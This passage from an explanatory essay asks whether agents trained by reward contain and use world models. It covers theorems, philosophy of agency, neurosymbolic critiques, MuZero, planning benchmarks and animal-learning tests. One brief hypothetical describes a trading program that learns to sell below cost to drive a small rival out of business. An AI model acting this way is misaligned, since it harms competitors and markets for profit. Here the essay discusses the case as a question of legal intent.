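With P = 0.7, a failure rate of 0.1 and goals of depth 101, this is √(0.42 / 90), or about 0.07, so the estimate must lie between 0.63 and 0.77. A failure rate of 0.9 on goals of depth 901 would give the same accuracy. Even a poor agent must therefore encode an accurate model if it sometimes achieves very long goals. For a rare transition with probability 0.01, however, the first agent's error can be as large as 0.015, so the agent may have learned nothing about whether the transition ever happens.

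By contrast, Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent optimises only its next step, its policy places no useful limit on the transition probabilities, even when it is optimal. Suppose we ask the agent on A to be on B one step later. It should step right whether the step works 70% of the time or 20%, because stepping down never gets it there. We can therefore infer from its choice which action is better, but not how much better.

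The paper also tests the procedure on agents that break the theorem's assumptions. These agents were trained on records of random behaviour in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for any of them. The extracted models were still accurate on average, and they became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

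The theorem gives the second position a precise but conditional form. If reward training produces an agent that can reach many long goals, the agent's policy must encode a model of the environment. The theorem doesn't establish whether reward training produces such agents.

### A model in the policy and a model in use

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free route to general agents, but they state that they have proved only that the policy contains a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. A small table of habits illustrates the difference.

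An agent can be trained by reward on the ten goals on the slippery grid, using a table with one row for each value of *r* from 0 to 9. It gets 1 point each time it reaches its goal. After enough trials, the rows for 0 to 6 will favour stepping right and the rows for 7 to 9 will favour stepping left, because those moves earned more. Applying the extraction procedure to this table shows that the slippery step works between 65% and 74% of the time. But the agent has only ten stored responses and predicts nothing when it acts, and it is an observer who calculates the probability by comparing the rows.

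*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) says that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a model of the world. The table contains one in that loose sense, but it has no representation of the slippery floor, because the agent never uses that information.

Defenders of the second position can reply that the table works only because the list of goals is short. The number of possible goals grows extremely fast with depth, and no network of realistic size could store a response to each. If an agent succeeds on goals it never trained on, it must be computing its answers from something more compact, and a reusable model is the obvious candidate. This is a good argument, but it depends on the agent's limited size and its success on new goals, and the theorem requires neither. The proof needs the regret bound for only about *n* goals, which a table could cover.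 Even an agent with a compact model might use it for a shortcut instead of comparing possible futures.

The authors see a similar weakness in the good regulator theorem of 1970, which supposedly proved that anything able to control a system must be a model of it. They say its proof counts any deterministic policy as a model, even one that takes the same action everywhere. Their own theorem avoids that problem because the extracted model predicts what the environment will do. But perhaps only someone outside the agent ever makes that prediction.

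### Extensions and limits found in 2026

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the original assumptions. The agent may now choose at random, provided its failure rate is below one half. The proof requires this limit because an agent that picks its first move by tossing a coin achieves at least half the best possible success rate on these either-or goals, and its choices reveal nothing. The agent may also have an incomplete view of its surroundings. For deterministic agents, Cifuentes also obtains the model from simpler goals that join only two sequences with "or".

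The proof for agents with an incomplete view also shows how little foresight the goals require. After its first move, an agent can wander at random and still do as well as possible, because it has no deadline and will eventually reach the slippery square often enough. Cifuentes notes that the agent only has to understand the arithmetic for working out which goal is likelier. He adds that the result might fail if slow success were penalised, and that an agent would not need to know the hidden world if its goals referred only to what it observes. His theorem covers more agents than the original and, for the same reason, gives weaker evidence that those agents plan.

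*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) treats memory in a similar way. If an agent with an incomplete view does well on average at bets about future observations, its memory must distinguish between histories that make different futures likely. An agent that confuses two such histories will lose bets it could have won. But even perfect choices on fair bets do not in general reveal the agent's exact predictions. An observer needs bets with adjustable thresholds to recover them.

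Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, question the requirement of general competence. They prove that a suboptimal agent whose choices depend only on its current state and goal will exceed any given regret bound on some sufficiently deep goal. This doesn't contradict the original theorem, which requires the bound only up to a fixed depth, but it suggests that real agents will know some parts of their world well and others badly. An agent that shops online needs to know what happens when it logs in or submits an order, but it can be completely wrong about pages it never needs.

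Lu and colleagues therefore assess one transition at a time. For a transition with probability 0.7, a failure rate of 0.1 and a depth of 100, their bound on the error is about 0.03, less than half the original figure. Their procedure takes the true probability as an input, so it can check an agent against a known environment but can't be used to learn how an unknown one works.

*Inverting the Bellman Equation*, by Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), is the work closest to ordinary reward training. They study agents that learn a value for each move in each situation, and ask when those values determine a model. A single reward may not be enough. In the original grid, without the slippery floor, if the agent is on E and its goal is on C, moving up and moving right are both worth 8, because each leads to a square worth 9. These values alone don't show which move leads to B and which to F.

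When the same agent is also trained to reach A, with the same rewards, moving up from E is worth 8 for that goal too, but moving right is worth only 6, because F is three steps from A. Only B is worth 9 for both goals, so the move up must lead to B. These two goals are enough to tell all six squares apart. The paper proves more general versions of this result and shows that worlds with chance events usually need more goals. In experiments on a maze of four rooms, one goal was enough to recover an almost perfect model when moves always worked. The experiments used four goals when there was wind and twenty when the agent was sometimes teleported.

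Letcher and colleagues also trained an agent to move a simulated robot arm to four different positions. They extracted a model from the agent's values and trained new policies entirely inside that model, for goals the original agent never had, such as reaching a particular angular velocity. The new policies were close to optimal. The original agent's values therefore contained enough information for tasks far outside its training, but a separate algorithm had to extract and use it. Letcher and colleagues describe this as a hidden capability of the agent. It may be more accurate to call it a capability that others can build from the agent, since the experiment doesn't show that the agent could pursue a velocity goal by itself.

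### Creatures that test a move before making it

The philosopher Daniel Dennett had a vocabulary for the difference between containing a model and consulting one. Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, traces it to a paper of 1975 in which Dennett defended the law of effect. Dennett argued that all adaptive improvement depends on some process of generating variations and testing them. In two books of the 1990s he arranged such processes in a tower:

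- Darwinian creatures adapt only through natural selection over generations.
- Skinnerian creatures learn by trial and error during their lives.
- Popperian creatures run the trial internally and discard bad options before acting.
- Gregorian creatures use language and other social tools to benefit from discoveries that others have made.

The agent with the table is Skinnerian, because it can learn that a move is bad only by making it. AlphaZero is Popperian, because its engineers gave it a search through possible moves. In these terms, the second position is that Skinnerian training can produce a Popperian agent.

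That claim sounds contradictory if a creature can belong to only one category. Godfrey-Smith says Dennett mostly wrote as though this were so, but Godfrey-Smith prefers categories that overlap, so that one animal can be both Darwinian and Skinnerian. Overlapping categories suit trained networks better, because a network could acquire a habit of testing moves internally when that habit led to reward, much as it could acquire any other habit.

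Patrick Butlin, also a philosopher, asks what a system needs to count as an agent. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022) he compares AlexNet, a network trained to label images, with DQN, a model-free system that learned to play Atari games. AlexNet learns from the correct label for each image, and its answer has no effect on which image comes next. DQN's actions change what appears on the screen, and it learns to make some moves because they lead to reward later, even though they bring none immediately. Butlin calls this instrumental behaviour and considers it enough for a minimal form of agency, in which the system's goal comes from its learning history.

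Butlin introduced this condition because an influential earlier theory was too permissive. The philosopher Fred Dretske held that behaviour counts as action when a system has learned to produce it in response to an inner state, and has learned this because the state tracks something in the environment. AlexNet passes that test, since it learns to output "panda" when it is in a state that correlates with pictures of pandas. Yet Butlin thinks it would be odd to say that AlexNet pursues a goal.

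In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) adds a more demanding level. He argues that systems that search forward using a model of the environment can do what can reasonably be called acting for reasons. On the grid, a table that favours stepping right has a goal in his sense. An agent that steps right because it predicts that this leads to B and then C has both a goal and a reason for its move.

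Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, use a less demanding standard for intention. They compare model-free agents to what Daniel Kahneman called System 1, the fast and intuitive side of human thinking. People do many things intentionally without deliberating, such as braking at a red light, and philosophers have long argued that habitual actions can be intentional. If so, a machine that doesn't plan could still have intentions.

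Their interest is partly legal. Some acts, including fraud and certain attempts to drive a competitor out of business, are unlawful only because of what the person intended. If courts could never find intent in an algorithm, they couldn't enforce those laws against it.

A weak point in the argument is the definition of intent that Ashton and Franklin take from the legal scholar Antony Duff. On his definition, a person acts with the intention of bringing about a result if they want it, believe that the act might bring it about, and act because of that belief. An agent that looks up a stored preference has nothing that obviously corresponds to the belief. The comparison with human habits doesn't solve this problem. For that comparison, they rely on the philosopher Markus Schlosser, who holds that a habitual act is intentional only if the person consciously formed a relevant intention at some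 point. A driver who brakes at a red light out of habit once had to learn why, but a lookup table trained by reward never went through such a stage.

### Where they would disagree about a network that learned to plan

If Bush and colleagues are right that their model-free network for Sokoban plans, the writers discussed in this section would not all describe it in the same way.

Silver and his co-authors could take the Sokoban finding as confirmation, since players do badly at Sokoban if they push boxes without thinking ahead. Richens and colleagues also cite the finding, but their theorem doesn't predict it. The theorem is about agents that accept many goals on request, while a Sokoban network always pursues the same one. Even if the network accepted other goals, the theorem wouldn't predict planning, because a large enough lookup table could satisfy it without planning.

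In Dennett's terms, the network would be a Popperian creature shaped by Skinnerian training. Butlin's condition for acting for reasons is forward search with a model, and it doesn't seem to require that engineers built the model. The network should therefore qualify if its internal process predicts what each move leads to. If the process only strengthens a familiar route until it outweighs the others, the network would still have a goal, but Butlin's case that it acts for reasons would be much weaker.

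Ashton and Franklin already attribute intentions to agents that only look up a response, so on their view planning would not decide whether the network has intentions. But they describe model-free agents as choosing actions by looking them up, without reflection, which would be false of a network that evaluates plans. Such a network would come closer to meeting Duff's definition, because its prediction that a move leads to a result could serve as the belief that the definition requires.

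Ashton and Franklin disagree with Butlin most sharply over an agent that does not plan. A trading program might learn by trial and error to sell below cost whenever a small rival enters the market. It has no model of the rival and doesn't predict that the rival will close, but in training, higher profits followed this response. On Ashton and Franklin's account, a court could find that the program intended to drive the rival out. On Butlin's, the program has a goal and sells below cost because this led to profit, but it does not search forward, so his argument gives no ground for saying that it acted for the reason that the rival would close.

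## The third position: reasoning needs more than reward

A network that learns Sokoban from reward alone starts with random weights and has to discover how to look ahead. People who hold the third position consider this an unpromising way to get a reasoner, and think that systems that reason well get much of that ability from something other than reward. In one version of this view, Gary Marcus, Yann LeCun and Subbarao Kambhampati argue that engineers have to build in part of the machinery, such as explicit rules, a search procedure or an external checker. In the other, which Kambhampati also partly defends, human text supplies a language model's reasoning and reward only selects from it. If a network with no built-in machinery reasoned well because it had learned from text, that would count against the first version and fit the second.

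### Marcus: rules with variables

Marcus, a cognitive scientist, describes two traditions of AI research in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*. In one, researchers train neural networks on large amounts of data, which led to language models. In the other, they write knowledge down explicitly, using variables that stand for whatever items a rule applies to. Marcus says he has argued for thirty years that the two should be combined, an approach he calls neurosymbolic AI.

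The Tower of Hanoi puzzle shows how one rule with a variable can cover any number of disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third as a spare, and may move only one disk at a time and never put a disk on a smaller one. To move *n* disks, the player moves the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to the target peg, then moves the *n* − 1 on top of it. The same rule solves the puzzle with three disks, which takes 7 moves, and with ten, which takes 1,023. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus defends a 2025 paper by Apple researchers in which language models solved the puzzle with few disks but broke down with more.

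This kind of breakdown doesn't prove that the model lacks the rule. If it has a 99.9% chance of getting each move right, it will complete 7 moves without error 99% of the time but 1,023 moves only 36% of the time. A person who knows the rule would make mistakes too. The result is better support for Marcus's advice to use explicit rules where reliability matters than for the claim that networks can't learn rules.

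Marcus also objects to starting from random weights. *Rethinking A.I. Part 2* (Simanaitis, 2025) summarises Marcus's New York Times essay, which asked for world models and built-in core knowledge as well as symbolic tools. *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) argues that larger networks and more data will not be enough, and calls the neurosymbolic field a "broad church". That breadth makes the position hard to test. A language model that writes and runs a program is already a hybrid of networks and symbols, so either side can cite its successes as evidence.

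### LeCun: a world model with search over actions

Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer at New York University, wants engineers to build planners into AI agents. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he said that almost none of today's agentic systems can predict the outcomes of their actions, and warned that this might be dangerous.

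LeCun's slides for the lecture, which share the title *World Models* with the survey, contrast two kinds of agent. The first maps a state directly to an action and can't predict the action's effects. He puts language-model agents in this group. The second searches for a sequence of actions whose predicted outcome meets its objective and respects its safety constraints. This search can run on several levels, with higher levels predicting further ahead in less detail. For a trip from his office to Paris, a high level might choose "get to the airport" and a lower level might choose between taxi and train.

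LeCun advises researchers to abandon reinforcement learning in favour of model-predictive control, in which a system plans several steps ahead, carries out the first part of the plan, observes the result and plans again. Engineers would build the planner, and would use reward training only to correct its world model or its critic, which scores outcomes, when a plan's real outcome differs from the predicted one. LeCun has a commercial stake in the argument, because he chairs AMI Labs, which has raised over $1 billion to develop world models.

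*Tycho* (2026) describes a recent system with built-in search. The system learns a program that models a puzzle game, checks that the program reproduces the moves observed so far, and uses it to search for actions that complete the level. The check cannot guarantee that the program will predict new situations correctly. Tycho therefore takes one action at a time and continues with a plan only while the real screen matches the prediction.

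LeCun's description of language-model agents is too sweeping. A model that writes "pushing this box up will trap it" has at least stated a predicted consequence before acting, though the sentence may not affect its choice.

### MuZero: engineers wrote the search, training filled it in

The best-known system that combines a learned model with built-in search is MuZero, which Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind described in 2020. It learned Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, and it uses three learned functions:

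- one turns the observed position into an internal state;
- one takes an internal state and a move, and predicts the reward and the next internal state;
- one takes an internal state and predicts its value and a probability for each move.

Before every real move, MuZero runs many simulated ones through these functions and stores the results in a tree. At each branch it follows the move with the highest score. In simplified form, the score is

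score(a) = Q(a) + P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

Q(a) is the average result of move a so far, P(a) is the probability the network gives it, n(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the index of the current simulation. The second term favours moves that the network gives a high probability or that the search has rarely tried.

Suppose that on square A of the six-square grid, the network gives "right" a probability of 0.3 and "down" 0.7. Its model and value estimates are already correct, so they predict a total of 8 for going right and 6 for going down, which we rescale to 1 and 0. An untried move has a value of 0. In the first simulation, "down" scores 0.7 and "right" 0.3, so the search tries "down". It tries "down" again in the second simulation and switches to "right" in the third. After 20 simulations, it has tried "right" 18 times and "down" twice.

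MuZero uses these proportions, 0.9 and 0.1, as an improved policy. It chooses its real move from them. Training then shifts the network's own probabilities from 0.3 and 0.7 towards 0.9 and 0.1, and corrects the predicted rewards and values using what happened in the game. The improved network guides the next search, which produces better proportions to train on.

MuZero fits the definition of reward-only training, because it learns only from its own games. It also plans, but engineers wrote the search procedure, and training supplied the predictions that the search uses. Supporters of the second position can credit reward with the learned model, while LeCun can reply that the model would choose no moves without the search.

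### Kambhampati: a generator and a checker

Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, puts the built-in part outside the network. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) proposes the LLM-Modulo framework, in which a language model suggests a plan and an external verifier checks it. If the plan fails, the verifier can return the error so the model can try again.

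Blocksworld, a standard planning puzzle, is a simple example. Blocks a and c stand on a table, d sits on c, and the goal is to put c on a. A robot hand can hold one block at a time and can lift a block only if nothing is on it. If the model generates a plan to pick up c and stack it on a, the verifier reports that c is covered. The model might then generate a plan to take d off c, put d down, pick up c and stack it on a, which the verifier accepts.

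A correct verifier never accepts an invalid plan, but it can't make the model find a valid one. If each proposal has an independent 10% chance of being valid, 15 proposals have a 79% chance of including at least one valid plan. But if the model never proposes a move that every valid plan requires, more attempts won't help.

Engineers can leave more of the planning to the symbolic part. In one setup in *SokoBench* (2026), the language model only translates a Sokoban puzzle into a formal description, and a conventional planner solves it. In *Planning in the LLM Era*, Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026) describe a shift towards using language models to write a solver for a whole family of problems. People can verify the solver once and then run it efficiently.

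Kambhampati's *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) argues that training a model on planning examples only turns planning into approximate retrieval from memory. One way to test this is to make familiar planning problems look unfamiliar, since a model that retrieves plans should then do badly.

### Planning puzzles with the names removed

Researchers run this test by renaming everything in a puzzle. In "Mystery Blocksworld", the solution above looks like this:

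| Ordinary version | Renamed version |
|---|---|
| Take d off c | Feast d from c |
| Put d down | Succumb d |
| Pick up c | Attack c |
| Stack c on a | Overcome c from a |

The model receives a description of what each action requires and changes. For example, "attack" requires facts called Province, Planet and Harmony, which correspond to a clear block, a block on the table and an empty hand. Renaming doesn't change the rules of the puzzle, so a conventional planner, which treats names as arbitrary labels, does equally well on the original and renamed versions. A perfect symbolic reasoner would too. But a system that relies on having seen many sentences about stacking blocks gets no help from action names like "feast".

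The new names can cause trouble of their own. Words like "attack" suggest irrelevant meanings, so a model might fail because they mislead it. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) avoids this by using labels such as "act3". Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, use random strings. They generated 360 new tasks from eight domains, turned off the models' access to tools, and checked every plan with a validation program:

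| System | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |

The first two rows resemble the results that made Kambhampati's case persuasive. On PlanBench, an earlier benchmark whose Blocksworld puzzles had at most five blocks, language models often wrote plausible plans that failed validation, especially when the terms in the puzzles were renamed. The new tasks include puzzles with up to 477 blocks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more of the new tasks than Scorpion Maidu, a planner that won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition, but Gemini used far more computing power. Scorpion Maidu had one processor core and 30 minutes per task.

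Corrêa and colleagues also found that Gemini 3.1 Pro, in its written reasoning, consistently identified the puzzle behind the random names in four domains, including Blocksworld and Sokoban, and never in the other four. The number of tasks it solved fell by 7 in each group, from 104 to 97 in the recognised domains and from 141 to 134 in the others. If recognition explained its success, the drop should have been larger in the domains it didn't recognise. This is good evidence that the model can apply unfamiliar rules, although the drop in both groups suggests that familiar names still help.

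These results are evidence against the claim that a language model needs a separate symbolic component to solve such puzzles. They are weaker evidence against Kambhampati's practical advice, because Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 tasks with ordinary names, and a user needs a verifier to know which of its plans are sound.

Solving a planning puzzle doesn't always require planning. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, tested Gemini 3 Pro on Blocksworld puzzles that mostly allow a simple strategy of clearing away whatever covers each block you need, then stacking those blocks in order. The model found the shortest possible plan for some puzzles with more than 100 goal blocks. It also succeeded when the researchers disguised the towers as an abstract graph, though it then began to fail at about 90 goal blocks.

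In a further test, each tower contained two goal blocks, so the simple strategy was no longer enough. The model still solved about 58% of puzzles, but the share solved with the shortest plan fell from 21% to 10%. (The paper also says that successful plans for the ordinary puzzles were always optimal, which is hard to reconcile with 58% solved and 21% optimal.) A model can follow the clear-and-stack strategy by applying a general rule to new items, without comparing possible futures. High Blocksworld scores may therefore be better evidence of symbolic reasoning than of planning.

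A model that can write a good plan may fail to use that ability when it acts. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026), the best configuration solved 78% of solvable tasks when it wrote a complete plan in advance, but no agent solved more than 40% when acting through tools. The models tested were older, so these scores are not a guide to current ones. The agents could have looked up the task, written the whole plan and carried it out, but they mostly acted without checking the current state, and a single illegal action ended the attempt.

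### A model that learned to imagine before reward training

*Train an Imaginative Agent* (October 2026) tests more directly what reward adds to an existing ability to look ahead. The researchers took a network that can read and generate both text and images, and first trained it on Sokoban solutions in which a picture of the resulting board followed each move. The network learned to propose a move, draw its result and continue from the drawing. A comparison model started from the same network and trained on the same tasks, but learned only the moves.

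The researchers trained both models on puzzles with two boxes, then tested them on puzzles with four, showing them the real board only once every five moves. Before any reward training, the imagining model solved 40% and the comparison model 2%. When the researchers replaced the imagined pictures with blank ones, the imagining model's success rate fell to 1%, which suggests that it used what the pictures showed. Blank pictures were also unlike anything in its training, so their unfamiliarity may explain part of the fall.

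The researchers next trained the models on three-box puzzles, giving a reward of 1 for solving the puzzle and 0 otherwise. The comparison model's training reward rose from almost zero to about 15%, but it still solved almost none of the test puzzles, which had three or four boxes and tempting wrong moves. One imagining model, trained earlier to compare whole plans, improved from 30% to 41% on these tests. Another, trained earlier to check individual alternative moves, improved from 30% to 50%.

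Reward also changed how the models used imagination. Before reward training, the first of these models often drew up a second plan whether or not it predicted that the first would fail. Afterwards, it did so only when it predicted failure, and it sometimes went on to a third plan, although its examples had never contained more than two. The number of moves it imagined per puzzle fell from 28 to about 22. Reward therefore taught the model when to look ahead, a skill it had already learned from the examples.

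The comparison doesn't show that reward can't create lookahead. The training method compares eight attempts at the same puzzle, and a group in which all eight fail provides no training signal. If a model solves 2% of puzzles, a group contains at least one success only 15% of the time. At 30%, the figure is 94%. The comparison model may have improved little because it rarely succeeded, and it trained for only 200 steps. It also did less computation before each move, since it drew no pictures.

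The study also gives limited support to the claim that engineers must build in search. The agent had no separate search procedure. Its network learned from training examples to imagine and compare outcomes, but a conventional search algorithm had produced the alternative plans in those examples, so the agent still needed an outside system that could already plan.

### Does learning make built-in structure unnecessary?

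*The bitter lesson*, a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, who also co-wrote *Reward is enough*, is the best-known reply to people who want built-in structure. According to a Scientific American article on neurosymbolic AI, Sutton argued that researchers since the 1950s have kept assuming that computers need human insights about how the world works. In his view, general methods that can use more computing power have repeatedly overtaken systems built on those insights. The planning scores fit this pattern, because GPT-5 solved 205 tasks without a planner attached, two years after researchers had concluded that language models couldn't plan.

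But leading game-playing systems have kept search. AlphaZero learned without human games, and MuZero without being given a simulator of the rules, yet both search a tree of possible moves. AlphaGo Zero, an earlier Go program, was rated more than 2,000 Elo points lower when it played from its network without searching. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as much. Scientific American also cites AlphaGeometry, a neurosymbolic system that solves olympiad problems.

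Sutton could accept most of these examples, because he names search alongside learning as a method that improves with more computing power. He objected to building in what people know about a particular subject, so his argument counts against Marcus's core knowledge more than LeCun's search over actions. Some very demanding games don't require built-in search. OpenAI Five, which learned by playing against itself, beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019 without searching through future moves, though this doesn't show whether it planned internally.

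### The other version: text supplies the reasoning

The version that attributes reasoning to human text doesn't require a special mechanism. Before reward training, a language model learns to predict many proofs, program corrections and arguments, including passages where people notice mistakes and start again. It can then produce similar reasoning, though not always when it would help, and reward training makes the useful kinds more frequent.

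*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this approach to methods that predate large-scale reward training of reasoning models. In one, STaR, a model writes out its reasoning for many problems and then trains on the attempts that led to correct answers.

An idealised calculation shows what selection can do. Let p(m) be the probability that the model uses method m, and r(m) the probability that the method gives a correct answer. If the model trains on its correct answers until it reproduces their mixture, the new probability is

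p′(m) = p(m) · r(m) / Σ p(k) · r(k)

where the sum runs over all the methods k. Suppose the model uses a careful method 20% of the time and a shortcut 80% of the time, and that they succeed in 90% and 30% of cases. Its overall success rate is 42%. After one round of selection, it uses the careful method 43% of the time, and after three rounds 87%. Its success rate has risen to 82%, although neither method has improved. A method with a starting probability of zero would stay at zero.

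Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) similarly say in *Position* that a common form of RLVR is close to ordinary training on the model's own filtered answers. The verifier in LLM-Modulo checks plans while the system is in use, whereas in RLVR its judgements affect the weights during training, which they compare to compiling the verifier's signal into the model. They also suggest that human-sounding reasoning may imitate routines in the training text.

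It is hard to tell when selection has produced something new. Suppose a solution needs ten steps in a row and the base model takes each one with a probability of 0.1. It will write the whole solution about once in ten billion attempts. If training raises each probability to 0.9, the model will write it about 35% of the time. The base model could already take each of the ten steps, but in practice nobody would have seen it put them together. Whether reward "only selects" therefore depends on how rarely the base model can produce a solution and still be credited with it. This is why researchers compare models before and after reward training over many attempts.

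One version of this position is that language models get their reasoning from people. It does not apply to game-playing networks that have never learned from text. So if Bush and colleagues are right that a Sokoban network learned to plan from reward alone, that network is a counterexample to the claim that engineers must build in planning, but not to the claim about language models.

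## Whether behaviour alone can tell a planner from a habit

On the six-square grid, the model-free and model-based agents behaved identically until the goal moved. Psychologists used this kind of test on rats long before anyone trained a neural network. After training the rats, they changed something so that a habit and a plan would lead to different actions.

### Mazes, levers and unwanted food

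In 1930, the psychologists Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik published a maze experiment in which one group of hungry rats found food at the end of the maze every day, while another group found none until the eleventh day. If only reward produces learning, the second group should have learned nothing in its first ten days. The policy-gradient update implies the same, because a return of 0 leaves the weights unchanged. Yet soon after first finding food, the second group made about as few wrong turns as the rats that had been fed there from the start. Tolman called this *latent learning*. The rats had apparently learned the layout without reward and used it once there was food to reach.

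Behaviourists replied that leaving the maze might itself be a small reward, so the unfed rats could have formed weak habits that food then strengthened. This is possible under the exponential rule from the grid, where a preference of 0.5 for the correct turn over the wrong one gives the correct turn a probability of 62%. If hunger and the prospect of food multiply all preferences by four, the probability rises to 88% without any new learning about the route.

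In the other experiment, a detour task, three paths of different lengths led to food, and the two shorter ones shared their final stretch. The rats learned to prefer the shortest path and to take the middle one when a block closed only the shortest. Tolman and Honzik then blocked the shared stretch. A rat that relied only on ranked habits should have backed out of the shortest path and tried the middle one. Most rats took the longest path, as if they had worked out that the block closed both others.

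*Outcome devaluation* became the standard test. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) describes a typical version. A rat learns to press one lever for pellets of one flavour and another lever for pellets of a second flavour. The experimenter then makes one flavour unpleasant, for example by pairing it with illness in a different place. Finally, the rat can press either lever, but neither delivers food, so the rat cannot learn during the test that one lever now produces something unpleasant. The second lever shows whether the rat avoids one food in particular or has just lost interest in pressing.

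| Change after training | Expected from a habit | Expected from a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Food appears in a maze explored without it | Gradual improvement | A good route almost at once |
| A block closes a stretch shared by two paths | Try the next-best path, which is also closed | Take the path that avoids the block |
| One of two foods becomes unwanted | Press both levers as before | Press the lever for the other food |

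Rats often pass the devaluation test early in training and, under some conditions, fail it after much more practice. A rat can therefore press a lever at first because of what it delivers and later out of habit. But passing the test only requires the rat to predict which flavour a lever produces, which takes much less foresight than searching through the moves of a Sokoban puzzle.

### The two-step task

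Devaluation gives the experimenter one informative test per animal. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, used a task that provides a similar test on every trial. The player first chooses between options A and B. Option A leads to second stage a on 70% of trials and to second stage b on the other 30%, and option B does the reverse. At the second stage the player makes another choice, which may pay money. The chances of payment drift slowly, so the player always has something new to learn.

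We can do the arithmetic if we leave out the second choice and let each stage either give a reward or not. Suppose the player expects every option and stage to be worth 0.5, chooses A, reaches b by the rare transition, and gets a reward of 1. The learning rate is 0.4.

A simple model-free learner credits the option it chose:

A = 0.5 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.7

B = 0.5

It will tend to repeat A. A model-based learner credits the stage where the reward appeared, which raises b to 0.7 and leaves a at 0.5. It then works out what each option is likely to lead to:

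A = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.56

B = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.64

It will tend to switch, because B is the usual way to reach b. To turn these values into probabilities, we multiply them by 5, so that small differences count, and apply the exponential rule:

| What happened after choosing A | Model-free learner repeats A | Model-based learner repeats A |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | 73% | 60% |
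| Rare transition, reward | 73% | 40% |
| Common transition, no reward | 27% | 40% |
| Rare transition, no reward | 27% | 60% |

The model-free learner's choice depends only on whether it got a reward, but a rare transition reverses the reward's effect on the model-based learner's choice.

Daw and colleagues gave 17 people 201 trials each and found both patterns in their choices. On average, people repeated rewarded choices more often, as a habit learner would, but reward also had a different effect after rare transitions than after common ones, as it would for a planner. When the researchers fitted a mixture of the two learners to each person's choices, the median weight was 61% for the model-free part and 39% for the model-based part. Only 10 of the 17 people showed the planner's pattern in their individual estimates. Brain scans showed that activity in the ventral striatum, which researchers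 had associated with model-free learning, reflected both kinds of valuation in roughly the same proportions as people's choices.

A player has little incentive to plan in this task. Akam and colleagues simulated both learners with their best settings, and each won on about 56% of trials, compared with 50% for random choice. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016), in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, also found that planning does not improve performance on the task. People who have heard the rules may plan anyway, but an animal will plan only if planning is worthwhile, and the same is true of a network that learns only from reward.

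### How a habit can imitate the planner

Akam and colleagues examined a simplified task in which planning earns more reward. The common transition occurs 80% of the time. One stage gives a reward on 80% of visits and the other on 20%, and the two stages occasionally swap probabilities. The model-based learner was rewarded on 65% of trials and the simple model-free learner on 59%.

The change made the simple model-free learner, which ignores transitions, seem in the analysis to take them into account. When a learner strongly prefers one option, that option is usually the correct one. After a correct choice, 80% of trials end in either a common transition with a reward or a rare transition without one, compared with 20% after a wrong choice. The learner tends to repeat its choice after those two outcomes because it already preferred that option. Akam and colleagues removed this false effect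 by adding a term for the tendency to repeat correct choices.

Their other objection is more serious, because it doesn't depend on a flaw in the statistics. Suppose a model-free learner treats the outcome of the last trial as part of its current situation. It needs a table with four rows:

| Last trial | Learned response |
|---|---|
| Reward at a | Choose A |
| No reward at a | Choose B |
| Reward at b | Choose B |
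| No reward at b | Choose A |

Trial and error can fill in this table. If the learner has been choosing at random, a reward at a means there is an 80% chance that a is the better stage. Choosing A wins 68% of the time when a is better and 32% when b is better, so after a reward at a, A wins with probability 0.8 × 0.68 + 0.2 × 0.32, or about 0.61, and B with probability about 0.39. After enough trials, A has the higher value in that row, and the other rows fill up in the same way.

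If this learner chooses A, reaches b by the rare transition and gets a reward, its third row applies and it switches to B, as the planner would. But it does so without predicting where B leads. In the terms used for the grid, it has a habit, though the habit responds to a richer description of the situation than the experimenter had in mind.

A longer record of behaviour can distinguish this particular habit from planning. The planner builds its estimates over many trials, so a reward has a gradually shrinking effect on its later choices, while the four-row table responds only to the last trial. Akam and colleagues then simulated a better imitator, which keeps a running estimate of which stage currently gives more reward and has a fixed response to each possibility. Earlier trials affected its choices much as they affected the planner's, and it won about as often. The researchers could still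 tell the two apart by fitting both models to the simulated choices and comparing the probability each gave those choices. But that works only if the right model is among the candidates, which nobody can guarantee for a rat or a large network.

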